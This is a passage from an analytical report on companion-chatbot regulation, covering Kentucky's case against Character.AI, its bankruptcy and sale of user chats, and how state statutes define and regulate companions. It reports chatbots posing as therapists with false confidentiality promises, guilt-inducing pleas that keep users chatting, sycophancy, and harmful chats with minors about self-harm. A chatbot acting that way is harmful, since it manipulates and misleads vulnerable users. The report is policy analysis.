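| 5 | It profited from deception and from minors' data | Unjust enrichment |

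Kentucky calls Character.AI a "defective and unreasonably dangerous product" but makes no product liability claim, so it can win without persuading a judge that an app is a product. The state also argues that Section 230 doesn't apply, because the company's own model generated the messages. It wants $2,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection act, the return of profits and a permanent injunction. If the company broke an injunction under that act, each breach could cost it up to $25,000.

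The evidence of deception is fairly strong because it is mostly the company's own public statements. In early 2024 the company wrote on its website that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Kentucky compares such statements with reported chats about sex, self-harm and extreme dieting. It also quotes Shazeer, who said in January 2023 that Character.AI would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". The FDA might also have treated that remark as evidence of intended use.

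There is much less public evidence on child users. Kentucky says the company tracked its American users by age group, including those who said they were under 13, but the state blacked out the figures because it had received company documents under a confidentiality agreement. The two children it describes at length lived in Florida and Colorado. Kentucky cites a *60 Minutes* broadcast, which reported that the Colorado child, 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, had mentioned suicide to the app 55 times before she died and that the app never alerted her parents.

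Better figures on children emerged only when the company tried to sell its accounts. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that, according to the states' objection, over 2.1 million of more than 21 million American accounts belonged to minors. That is about a tenth, and the true share is probably higher, because until late 2025 the company relied on the ages users declared.

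### What the company changed, and when

The table sets the company's main changes, most of them as Kentucky describes them, beside the legal pressure it faced at the time.

| Date | Legal pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sued that day | A pop-up directing users to a suicide lifeline after certain phrases, and a notice after an hour's use |
| 12 December 2024 | Two Texas families had sued three days earlier | Minors limited to characters that staff had reviewed, and no longer able to publish their own |
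| 25 March 2025 | Lawsuits were pending | Reports telling parents how long a child spent with which characters, but not what they discussed |
| By 1 October 2025 | Disney had demanded the removal of its characters | Removal of those characters |
| 29 October 2025 | Three more families had sued in September, the FTC and Australia had demanded information, and senators had introduced the GUARD Act | An end to open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |

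The dates suggest, but don't prove, that private lawsuits influenced the company. Engineers could hardly have built the October 2024 changes in a day, so the company must have started work before Garcia filed, though it may have known the suit was coming. None of the listed changes came soon after the May 2025 ruling. By the time of the most drastic change, the company faced so many kinds of pressure that nobody can attribute it to a single legal theory. The Kentucky and Pennsylvania suits can't have caused that change, because both came later.

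Disney had the clearest success, using only a letter. It complained partly about sexual and harmful chats, but it asked Character.AI to take down named characters, which a company can do quickly and anyone can check. A parent who wants a chatbot to stop encouraging dependence is asking for something much harder to specify.

In December 2024, Character.AI decided to strengthen the disclaimers on characters called "therapist" or "doctor" instead of banning them. More than a year later, an investigator for Pennsylvania found a character presented as a psychiatrist on the service.

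### Did the limits on minors work?

Nobody appears to have published results measuring the effect of the ban on open-ended chat. Kentucky alleges that children can still get in with a false birth date, despite the company's new age assurance system. It cites the *60 Minutes* team, who logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide help message after the company had announced the ban. Kentucky doesn't say whether the ban had taken effect by then. Minors could also still use Stories, a feature for setting up scenes between characters. Kentucky says Stories included explicit relationships and violence.

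Overall usage figures can't fill the gap. Kentucky said the service had over 20 million monthly users. By November 2026 the company was reporting 12 million current users, who averaged 120 minutes a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The fall might be partly due to teenagers leaving, but "current" and "monthly" may not mean the same thing. The time figures differ even more. Twelve million people averaging two hours a day would spend about 43 billion minutes a month on the service, but Kentucky cites a 2025 report of just over 2 billion.

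A useful study would estimate how many under-18s still chat through accounts registered to adults and how many moved to a companion with fewer safeguards. The company could have attempted the first estimate with its own age assurance system. For the second, researchers would have had to survey the teenagers who lost access.

### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the District of Delaware on 12 October 2026 (case No. 26-11603). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the service down if no suitable buyer came forward.

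Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which Character.AI emphasizes its high costs, listing them before potential liability from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. The case is therefore weak evidence that the law can drive a companion company out of business, because a company with lower costs might have survived the same lawsuits. Character.AI also calls itself an "entertainment platform" in the application, the category that would bring it closest to the free speech protection of games.

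Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the case. They warned that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. They also asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale. Jones quotes the notice's example of a chatbot that posed as a therapist in a test by consumer groups and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

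### The sale of users' chats

American bankruptcy law protects personal information mainly by holding a company to its own privacy policy. If the policy allows customers' data to be transferred to a buyer, the company can sell the data much like any other asset. If the policy forbids such transfers, an independent privacy ombudsman must first advise the court, and the judge may approve the sale only if nobody has shown that it would break other laws.

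The company argued that its policy allowed the transfer. The states pointed to the policy's statement that "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states had also objected to the proposed auction rules, but Rijo (2026) reported in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* that their objections would fail. Shannon approved the rules on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 18 November, the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, named Lucy Thomson as ombudsman.

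By then the company had chosen an opening bidder for most of its business, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and would take on some liabilities. The bidder had existed for one day, and the company later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing it. The deal depended on a court order transferring users' chats without their further consent, and the promises about the chats' privacy ended when the sale closed, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

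The coalition, now 42 attorneys general, filed its objection on 20 November. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, the states objected that users couldn't delete their data before the transfer, and that the buyer could resell it and wouldn't have to honour the old privacy policy. The chats included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and doctors.

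The auction produced a better price and an important concession on user data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company said that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The company also said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs, and that adults' chats would transfer only so that those users could keep using the service.

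The states' campaign, which centred on children's chats, probably helped bring about the exclusion of minors. But the exclusion protects only children whom the company identifies as minors. If a fifteen-year-old registered as an adult and the age assurance system missed her, her chats would be transferred with everyone else's.

Excluding the accounts from the sale would still leave Smirks and Pangs with the models, which the company has said it trains on users' conversations. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models, because a model can retain personal information after its maker deletes the original chats. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data, citing cases in which the FTC made companies destroy such models. In two of these cases, the companies had agreed to the orders in settlements. A bankruptcy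 judge is in a different position, because destroying the models would also take money from the company's creditors.

As of 5 December 2026, Judge Shannon had not ruled on the sale. He had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to close both deals around the end of the month.

### Voluntary limits under a new owner

The company says Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining its safety standards, but a statement in a press release gives parents little protection. The new owner could restore open-ended chat for teenagers unless a statute, contract or court order prevented it. It would have a commercial reason to consider this, because minors hold about a tenth of the American accounts.

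A court injunction would have been more durable. Kentucky asked for one that would also bind the company's successors, but the company entered bankruptcy first. It is now trying to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, which generally means that people with claims over past conduct must seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the buyer. The buyer would still have to obey the law when running the service. But the states' best immediate chance of getting binding limits is through a bankruptcy judge, whose main task is to settle debts and who has no particular expertise in child safety.

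Insolvency also weakens financial penalties, because a large fine does little to deter a company that has already run out of money. The two winning bids are worth about $52 million together. Fines for 26,000 violations at $2,000 each would use up all of it, even if Kentucky were the only creditor.

No appeals court reviewed Conway's distinction between an app and its conversations in this case. The case also leaves open whether a jury would find that a companion chatbot caused a death, and whether Section 230 protects a company when another user designed the character. Families' lawsuits against OpenAI may resolve the question of causation, but probably not the Section 230 question, because they concern ChatGPT's own replies rather than characters designed by other users.

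### The example app

If a teenager came to harm while using the example app, Conway's reasoning would best support the family's claims about features outside the conversation. They could argue that asking for a typed date of birth was a defective way to keep out younger children. They might also challenge the daily check-in, because the company decided that the character should ask about users' moods every morning. A claim based only on the character's replies would be weaker, and the company would argue that the claim concerned expression.

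If the company failed, its mood records and chats could be among its most valuable assets. Before collecting any, it could promise in its privacy policy to delete them rather than sell them, and a bankruptcy court would have to take that promise into account. Raising the minimum age from 13 to 18 would protect teenagers only as long as the owner kept the rule.

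## How companion chatbot statutes define what they cover

Whoever buys Character.AI could drop the company's voluntary limits on minors, but not a statutory duty. By 1 September 2026 twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, according to Tobey and colleagues. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. These laws are written for chatbots, so nobody has to argue that a companion is a medical device, a social network or a game. Legislators still had to decide which chatbots to cover, and their definitions differ considerably.

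In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. About half were on companions, and the bills defined the product in eleven ways. The laws compared here take three approaches. California and Washington define a companion by what it can do, and New York and Oregon by how it behaves. Colorado and four other states cover almost any system that simulates human conversation. The proposed federal GUARD Act instead defines a companion by whether its maker designed or marketed it to simulate companionship.

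### California and Washington: what a chatbot can do

California's law covers an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The rest of the sentence, which Gluck quotes, gives ways of meeting those needs, including showing humanlike features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

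To be covered, a system must have the interface, respond in a humanlike way and be able to meet social needs. It probably must also be able to sustain a relationship, but the words "including by" could mean that this is only one example of how a system meets those needs. On that reading, a chatbot that kept no memory of its users from one day to the next might still qualify if it could meet their social needs in a single conversation.

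Washington's definition doesn't mention social needs. It clearly requires both humanlike responses and the ability to sustain a relationship, because it joins them with "and". Gluck thinks California's reference to social needs may make its law the broader of the two. That holds only if sustaining a relationship is an example of how a chatbot can meet those needs. If California requires that ability as well, meeting social needs is an extra condition, and its definition is narrower than Washington's.

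Neither definition specifies what counts as a relationship. Someone who asks the same chatbot for a recipe every evening interacts with it often, but few people would call that a relationship. This gap matters because both laws depend on what a chatbot can do, whatever its maker intended. The Future of Privacy Forum warns in *The Rest of the West* that tutoring systems, coaching assistants and general-purpose chatbots could all be covered even if companionship isn't their main function. But a company can't avoid these laws by choosing its advertising carefully, as it can with medical device rules.

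Washington also defines a user as a natural person who interacts with the chatbot "for personal use". Gluck notes that this may exclude workplace systems.

### New York and Oregon: how a chatbot behaves

Oregon's law covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained, human-like platonic, intimate or romantic relationship" or companionship, if it does so in three ways:

- It keeps information from earlier sessions and uses it to personalise the conversation and encourage the user to continue.
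- It asks unprompted questions that suggest or concern emotional topics.
- It sustains an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

New York's 2025 law has nearly the same list. Both laws join the items with "and", so neither covers a chatbot that does only two of these things.

The Future of Privacy Forum calls this a behaviour-based definition, and warns that it too could cover tools whose makers neither designed nor marketed them as companions. But because the definition uses the word "designed", a maker such as OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT to help with tasks and that any resemblance to a friend is a side effect. A court would then have to decide whether to judge the design by the company's stated purpose or by the features it built and how it trained the model. Medical device law has much the same dispute over intended use.

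It is also unclear when a question counts as unprompted. A morning notification asking how the user is feeling plainly does. If a user mentions sleeping badly and the chatbot asks whether something is worrying him, the question may fall under Oregon's exclusion for "direct responses to user input", but it also raises a subject he hadn't mentioned. The law also doesn't specify how often a chatbot must ask unprompted questions before it counts as a companion.

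### Colorado and four others: any simulated conversation

The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarises the broadest type of definition. The act covers an AI system that is accessible to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction through adaptive textual, visual, or aural communications". Here too, a system must meet every element, but there are few, and none concerns memory, emotion or a relationship. Tobey and colleagues report that Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also cover bots that simulate human conversation and interaction.

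Colorado's bill seems to be deliberately broad. When its sponsors introduced it in February, the advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026) described conversational AI as a tool that people use for work and education and, increasingly, for companionship and emotional support. The first version covered any simulated conversation. The Colorado General Assembly narrowed it slightly in the April 2026 version by adding the word "adaptive", which probably excludes recorded phone menus.

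Much of the act's scope depends on how "primarily" is read. The trade association NetChoice argues that the act is about companion-style services for consumers, and wants the state to clarify that general-purpose productivity tools don't "primarily" simulate conversation. This is partly right, since many people use ChatGPT to get a task done and conversation is only the means. But the act separately exempts certain productivity tools for businesses. That exemption would be largely unnecessary if "primarily" already excluded productivity tools, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless.

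The table compares the elements a chatbot must have under each design.

| Element | California | Washington | New York and Oregon | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike conversation | Required | Required | Part of simulating a relationship | Must be the primary function |
| Ability to meet social needs | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Lasting relationship | Ability probably required | Ability required | Must be designed to simulate one | Not required |
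| Memory of earlier sessions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required | Not required |
| Unprompted emotional questions | Not required | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Ongoing personal dialogue | Not required | Not required | Required | Not required |

### The exemptions

Of the twelve laws, only Hawaii's has no exemptions for business chatbots or other narrow uses. The exemptions in the three West Coast laws, apart from those for games, compare as follows.

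| Use | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, productivity and business operations | Bots used only for these | Software that operates solely for these | Bots used only for these, unless they form an emotional relationship |
| Education | No exemption | Software that operates solely for education | Narrow, curriculum-based tools without open-ended companionship |
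| Patient or resident care | No exemption | Software that operates solely to support care in a facility | No exemption |
| Voice assistants | Stand-alone devices that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to elicit emotion | All stand-alone devices | Same as California |

The words "only" and "solely" make the exemptions hard to apply because many chatbots do several jobs. A shop's bot may track parcels and also answer general questions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many bills don't say whether a product's primary purpose is enough to exempt it. Read literally, California's wording would remove the exemption from an office assistant if one employee told it about his divorce. A court would probably look for a pattern of such use, but a company can't be sure of that.

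New York's exemption is easier to meet. It covers products whose makers design and market them primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general-purpose chatbot therefore has a reasonable chance of qualifying, though this depends partly on how its maker markets it.

Washington's law covers bots that are able to sustain a relationship, but it exempts a customer service bot unless the bot actually sustains one and also generates messages likely to elicit an emotional response. Whether the law covers a customer service bot therefore depends on its behaviour as well as its capability. An airline's bot that remembers a passenger's complaints could keep the exemption if its replies were unlikely to elicit an emotional response.

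States also treat educational tools differently. California's law doesn't exempt them, so an AI tutor avoids coverage only if it falls outside the main definition. Washington exempts only tools that are used in school or instructional settings and whose sole purpose is to support specific learning objectives. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks more interactive AI tutors may not qualify. A tutor that chats about a pupil's weekend to keep her interested may teach better, but it may also be less likely to qualify for the exemption.

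Only Oregon exempts software that supports patient or resident care in a facility. A talking robot that keeps nursing home residents company could qualify if that is all it does, but the same robot in a private home could not. The distinction makes some sense if staff monitor how residents use the robot, but the exemption doesn't require them to.

Oregon's exemption for voice assistants is the widest. It has no condition about relationships or emotion, so a company could put an affectionate character in a stand-alone speaker and argue that the law doesn't apply. The maker of a talking toy might argue the same. California and Washington prevented this by limiting the exemption to devices that don't sustain a relationship or generate messages likely to elicit emotional responses.

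Hawaii has no customer service exemption, so a company there has to show that its product doesn't meet the main definition. A simple billing bot probably falls outside it, since Tobey and colleagues don't list Hawaii among the five states with the broadest wording. A sales assistant that has a name and a cheerful personality and remembers its customers would be more likely to be covered in Hawaii than in a state with the exemption.

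### Five products under three designs

The next table applies the three designs to the example app and four other products to show how much the wording matters. The general-purpose chatbot answers questions on any subject and remembers users between conversations, but never sends the first message. The homework tutor is a stand-alone app that parents buy. It covers all school subjects, greets each child by name and remembers what the child found difficult. The smart speaker plays music, sets timers, answers questions and stores the household's favourite radio station. Colorado represents the five states with the broadest wording, although the exemptions in the other four may differ.

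| Product | California and Washington | New York and Oregon | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example app | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose chatbot with memory | Probably | Uncertain | Probably |
| Same chatbot with memory off | Uncertain | Probably not | Probably |
| Homework tutor | Possibly | No | Probably, unless an exemption applies |
| Smart speaker | Probably not | No | Probably not |

The example app clearly meets all five states' definitions. Its character is humanlike, remembers the subscriber and exists to provide company, which satisfies the definitions in California and Washington. New York and Oregon require an unprompted emotional question, and the daily mood check-in is one. Colorado's definition covers the app because members of the public can subscribe and its main function is conversation.

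A general-purpose chatbot with memory can hold a humanlike conversation and continue it a week later. Survey evidence that people use such chatbots for emotional support would help show that they can meet social needs. California's and Washington's exemptions don't help the maker, who can't say that people use the product only for productivity. In New York and Oregon, the chatbot clearly remembers users and discusses personal matters, but its maker can argue that it asks about feelings only in response to what the user has said, and that nobody designed it to simulate a relationship. The maker can also argue that New York's exemption for research and efficiency products applies.

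California's and Washington's definitions concern the whole system, which can still remember people when one user turns memory off for their own account. An operator that removes memory for everyone has a much better case that its chatbot isn't covered. But users can often reopen an old conversation with everything they wrote earlier still available to the model, and a few weeks of that might count as a relationship across multiple interactions. New York's and Oregon's definitions cover only chatbots that retain information from earlier interactions or sessions, so a chatbot without memory probably falls outside them. Colorado's definition doesn't mention memory, so turning it off doesn't affect whether a chatbot is covered there.

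The homework tutor remembers children and encourages them, which could count as a relationship under Washington's statute. It may not fit the state's exemption for narrow tools in instructional settings, because parents buy it for use at home and it covers every subject. In California, its maker would argue that help with fractions doesn't meet a social need. The tutor more clearly falls outside the New York and Oregon statutes because it never asks about emotional topics, and Oregon also exempts purely educational software. In Colorado, its maker would need an exemption because the tutor simulates conversation with the public. The exemption for a "narrow and discrete topic" is a poor fit because the tutor teaches the whole curriculum.

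The smart speaker is exempt in California, Oregon and Washington. New York's law needs no exemption to exclude a speaker that only answers commands, because such a speaker asks no unprompted emotional questions. Colorado's bill, as introduced, exempted voice assistants. The speaker could lose its exemption in California and Washington if the manufacturer replaced its software with a warm, talkative language model that remembered family quarrels. Even inventing bedtime stories that made a child laugh might be enough, because a laugh is an emotional response.

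### The cost of a broad definition

A broad definition covers products that few people would call companions. The maker of a language tutor or a cooking assistant may have to follow rules that legislators wrote after teenagers died, or pay a lawyer to confirm that the rules don't apply. This is likely to be harder for small companies than for OpenAI. Some may respond by making their chatbots more impersonal, even where friendliness helps people learn.

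British teenagers named ChatGPT more often than any other AI companion in McStay and Bakir's survey, so companion chatbot laws may be right to cover it. A law limited to "companion-style" services, as NetChoice proposes, would therefore miss much of the behaviour that worries parents and share the main weakness of the intended use test.

How broad a definition should be depends on the duties attached to it. A crisis protocol is useful in any chatbot where people might mention suicide, including one used mainly for spreadsheets. A limit on memory or affection would suit a virtual girlfriend better than an assistant that needs to remember a user's allergies. A legislature could therefore use a broad definition for crisis protocols and a narrower one for rules about emotional attachment. A single definition for both would either leave some chatbots without a needed crisis protocol or restrict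 others needlessly.

### How to escape a narrow definition

If a statute covers only chatbots that have every feature on a list, an operator can avoid it by removing one feature, and will choose the one whose loss hurts its business least. Companion chatbot companies are unlikely to give up memory, but unprompted emotional questions are easier to replace.

The company behind the example app could replace its morning check-in with a button labelled "Talk about my mood". The character would then ask the subscriber how she feels only after she tapped the button, so the question would be a response to her input. The character would still remember her and say that it missed her, and her relationship with it would hardly change. But if it asked no unprompted emotional questions, the company could argue that New York's and Oregon's laws no longer applied.

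Emotional statements may not count either, since both laws refer to questions. The replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested include a plea, "Please don't leave, I need you!", and a promise of "one more thing", neither of which is a question. A company could use both and still say that its character asked no unprompted emotional questions. That character would seem to many people more like a manipulative companion than one that politely asked about the user's day.

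This way of avoiding the law is less reliable in practice than on paper. Language models produce questions that their makers didn't plan, and a plaintiff with months of chat logs could search them for a single "Are you feeling lonely tonight?" The operator would argue that an occasional unplanned question isn't part of the design. It would have to test for such questions after every change of model, which would cost more than removing a button, though probably less than complying with the law.

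Legislators could close the gap by counting emotional statements as well as questions, or by requiring memory plus at least one of the other two behaviours. The second option would make the law much harder to avoid, but the law would again be too broad because it would cover any general-purpose chatbot that remembers its users and discusses their personal lives.

### What Colorado's draft rules clarify

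Colorado has gone furthest in explaining its definition. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page says that the chatbot act doesn't require rules, but that the attorney general thinks rules would make companies' obligations clearer. His department, the Colorado Department of Law, filed its draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) on 11 August 2026. Under the draft, a chatbot is "accessible to the general public" even if users have to register, subscribe or pay, but an internal tool for employees behind a restricted login is not.

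To decide whether a product qualifies for the business exemption, officials would consider all the circumstances, including whether any consumer can use the interface, whether the company markets the product mainly to businesses, and whether business functions determine its design. A company that sells the same assistant in two editions could probably exempt the office edition but not the public one.

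In July the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) asked the department to clarify the exemption for chatbots on a "narrow and discrete topic". Under the August draft, officials will consider whether the chatbot completes a bounded task, such as answering a billing question or booking an appointment. Chatbots that follow menus or fixed rules can also qualify, provided they can't generate sexually explicit material or hold a conversation about suicide or self-harm. A bot that answers one mention of suicide with a crisis line number is probably not holding a conversation, but the draft doesn't state this, so an operator might worry about losing the exemption by giving the number.

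Companionship isn't part of the main definition in Colorado's draft, but it matters for two exemptions. One, added by a Senate amendment, covers a feature within other software, such as a chat assistant in a banking app, if the feature is not for emotional companionship or dependent interaction. Features of social media platforms don't qualify for this exemption.

Officials would consider three factors when deciding whether a chatbot is "designed to simulate emotional companionship". The first is whether it has humanlike features, such as personalised dialogue and the option to give it a name, gender, avatar or fictional past. The second is whether the company promoted or "failed to address" either sycophancy or a combination of simulated empathy and constant validation. The third is whether the chatbot can recall and respond to the user's characteristics, preferences and past conversations.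 No single factor is decisive, so a company couldn't avoid being covered just by removing one feature, as it might in Oregon.

The words "failed to address" stretch the idea of design to include flattery that a company didn't intend but failed to fix in its model. Still, the factor fits the experimental evidence better than a list of visible features would, and it would give companies a reason to test for sycophancy.

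A separate list covers design that encourages "emotionally dependent interaction". Officials would look for features that increase emotional intensity from one session to the next, or that reward users for returning for reassurance. They would also consider whether the operator had safeguards, tested them, kept them working after model updates and fixed the weaknesses it found. These questions are sensible, but they mix up what a product is with how well its maker runs it, so no company could be certain for long whether the act covered it. A careful operator would be more likely to fall outside the act and its duties, and a banking assistant could lose its exemption because an update broke a safeguard.

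The August draft doesn't define "primarily simulates", the phrase that ChatGPT's position depends on. It does explain who makes a chatbot publicly available, and includes developers that sell or license one to a third party. If a companion brand rents its whole chatbot from another company, both might therefore be operators. The draft would also make it harder to pass off a companion chatbot as a video game, because officials would consider whether the chatbot is the game's main or only component.

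The August wording isn't final. The Colorado Department of Law warned in its *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) that comments might lead to significant changes, and it published an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw says that draft kept the effective date of 1 January 2027. He asks for at least twelve months after the final rules appear, because companies would otherwise learn the requirements only shortly before they apply. His complaint is fair for companies that don't yet know whether they are operators.

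In EPIC's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the decision to write rules. In October they urged the department to make the rules stronger, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing.

Courts have had little opportunity to interpret these definitions because only three of the twelve laws were in force by September 2026. By early December, no court appeared to have published a decision interpreting any of them. Any final rules in Colorado would bind only companies covered by that state's act, though officials in the four states with similar wording might borrow from them.

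### The example app

The example app falls under all three designs, but its company could avoid some of them much more easily than others. In New York and Oregon, replacing the daily check-in with a button might be enough to take the app outside the law, if the character asked no other unprompted questions about feelings. In California and Washington, the company would have to make the character unable to sustain a relationship, which would destroy the product. Colorado's law would cover the app even then, because a character with no memory can still simulate a conversation.

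The company would also have trouble blaming subscribers for the characters they share. Oregon's definition of an operator includes anyone who controls a platform that "allows or facilitates" interaction with a companion. A subscriber wrote the "trauma therapist" personality, but the company runs the platform, so the argument that users create the characters is much weaker under this definition than under medical licensing law.

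The app's levels and gifts don't affect whether it meets any of the main definitions. Under Colorado's draft rules, they might count against the company as features that encourage users to return, but only if it sought one of the exemptions for products that aren't companions. It would be unlikely to get one, because the app has a named character that remembers every subscriber.

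## What companion chatbot statutes require and how they are enforced

A company whose chatbot meets one of these definitions usually has to tell users that they are talking to an AI, respond to talk of suicide, and limit what the chatbot does with minors. In a few states, the company must also find out which of its users are minors. The earliest laws required little more than notices and a crisis protocol. The two newest, in California and New York, regulate in far more detail how a chatbot behaves with children.

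### Telling users that it is an AI

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has one of the mildest notice rules for adults, requiring operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Oregon's rule is nearly the same. Most people who download an "AI friend" know that it is software, so many operators may never have to show an adult a notice.

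Washington's rule is much stricter. According to Gluck's comparison of the three laws, operators must give every user a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, or every hour for minors. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human.

California and Oregon combine the notice for minors with a reminder to take a break, at least every three hours. Character.AI's users averaged two hours a day in total, and OpenAI says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, so the reminder reaches only the heaviest users. It may not reach all of them, because California's law doesn't specify how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour count.

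The available evidence gives little reason to expect that telling users a chatbot is an AI will have much effect. An AI label made no significant difference in the sycophancy experiments, but participants saw it only once and had no attachment to the chatbot, so the result doesn't show how repeated reminders affect someone who has used a companion for a year. Break reminders seem more promising because they interrupt the conversation and could work even on users who already know the chatbot is an AI. An operator could test this by randomly assigning long-term users to different reminders and comparing how long they keep chatting.

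### Crisis protocols and referral counts

All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues surveyed require operators to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help. Most bar operators from offering a chatbot without such a protocol. Washington lets operators use any "reasonable methods" of detection, but it extends the duty to eating disorders and requires measures against content that describes how to self-harm.

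The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is more demanding about method, requiring operators to use evidence-based ways of detecting suicidal thoughts or intent. The chatbot must give the user a link to the national 988 crisis line and, if the user keeps expressing such thoughts, provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. The act doesn't define that phrase, so it could mean a second, more insistent message or a far more expensive conversation with a trained person.

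A referral helps only if the user acts on it, and the *60 Minutes* team clicked past Character.AI's. The referral counts that states require won't show whether anybody called. From July 2027, operators in California must report each year how many referrals they made, and the state will publish the data. Washington and Oregon require operators to publish their own counts.

These referral counts are hard to interpret. An operator that reports 10,000 referrals may have more users, more distressed users, better detection or more false alarms than one that reports 1,000. The count would be more useful alongside the number of users and the share of test conversations in which the chatbot missed a clear statement of intent, but none of the three laws requires either figure. Oregon's first reports, due by the end of 2027, may also be nearly empty because they cover the preceding calendar year, when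 the law was not yet in force.

### Limits on what chatbots do with minors

Rhode Island's law and the law New York passed in 2025 have no special duties for minors. The other ten states in Tobey and colleagues' survey generally require reasonable measures to protect minors from sexually explicit content, manipulative engagement techniques and emotional dependence. SB 243 was one of the milder laws, requiring only the reminders and the prevention of sexually explicit material.

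Oregon's law addresses the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues studied. When a minor wants to end a conversation, the operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from generating unsolicited messages of loneliness, distress or abandonment, or otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. This clearly covers "Please don't leave, I need you!" but probably not "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which appeals to curiosity. The second message kept people in the chat more than twice as long. Oregon also restricts rewards and affirmations meant to maximise time spent, which would cover many daily bonuses but may not cover a teasing message.

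Connecticut's statute goes furthest of the twelve. It bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Almost any language model can produce almost any kind of conversation if a user tries hard enough, so the statute's reach depends largely on how courts interpret "reasonably foreseeable". A strict interpretation would effectively ban companion chatbots for minors.

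### Finding out who is a minor

Rules for minors do little if operators don't know which users are minors. SB 243 applied its rules for minors only to users whom the operator knew to be minors, which gave companies a reason not to ask users their age. Oregon's duties begin when the operator "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, so repeated mentions of an eighth-grade teacher should be enough. Washington's apply if the operator knows that a user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. Colorado and Georgia require operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, though Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit material.

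California's new law relies on age information from the user's operating system. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a separate statute requires operating systems to collect each user's age at account setup and send apps a signal with one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A chatbot operator that receives the signal is treated as knowing the user's age range. If there is no usable signal, as often happens when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser, the operator must reasonably determine that the user isn't a minor. The attorney general's proposed regulations for such cases would permit facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic checks, but not a typed date of birth.

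The statute on operating systems doesn't require anyone to verify the age entered on a phone, so a child could pass an app's age check by entering a false birthday during phone setup, but not a website's by typing the same birthday there. The arrangement will work best for children whose parents set up their phones.

### Adam's Law in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports that the bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

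The enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives an operator three options. It can determine users' ages and exclude everyone under 18, determine their ages and give children a protected version, or give everyone the protected version. Beyond its existing duties under SB 243, an operator that excludes children only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks of a new or substantially modified chatbot before releasing it. The assessment must cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe its tests, justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

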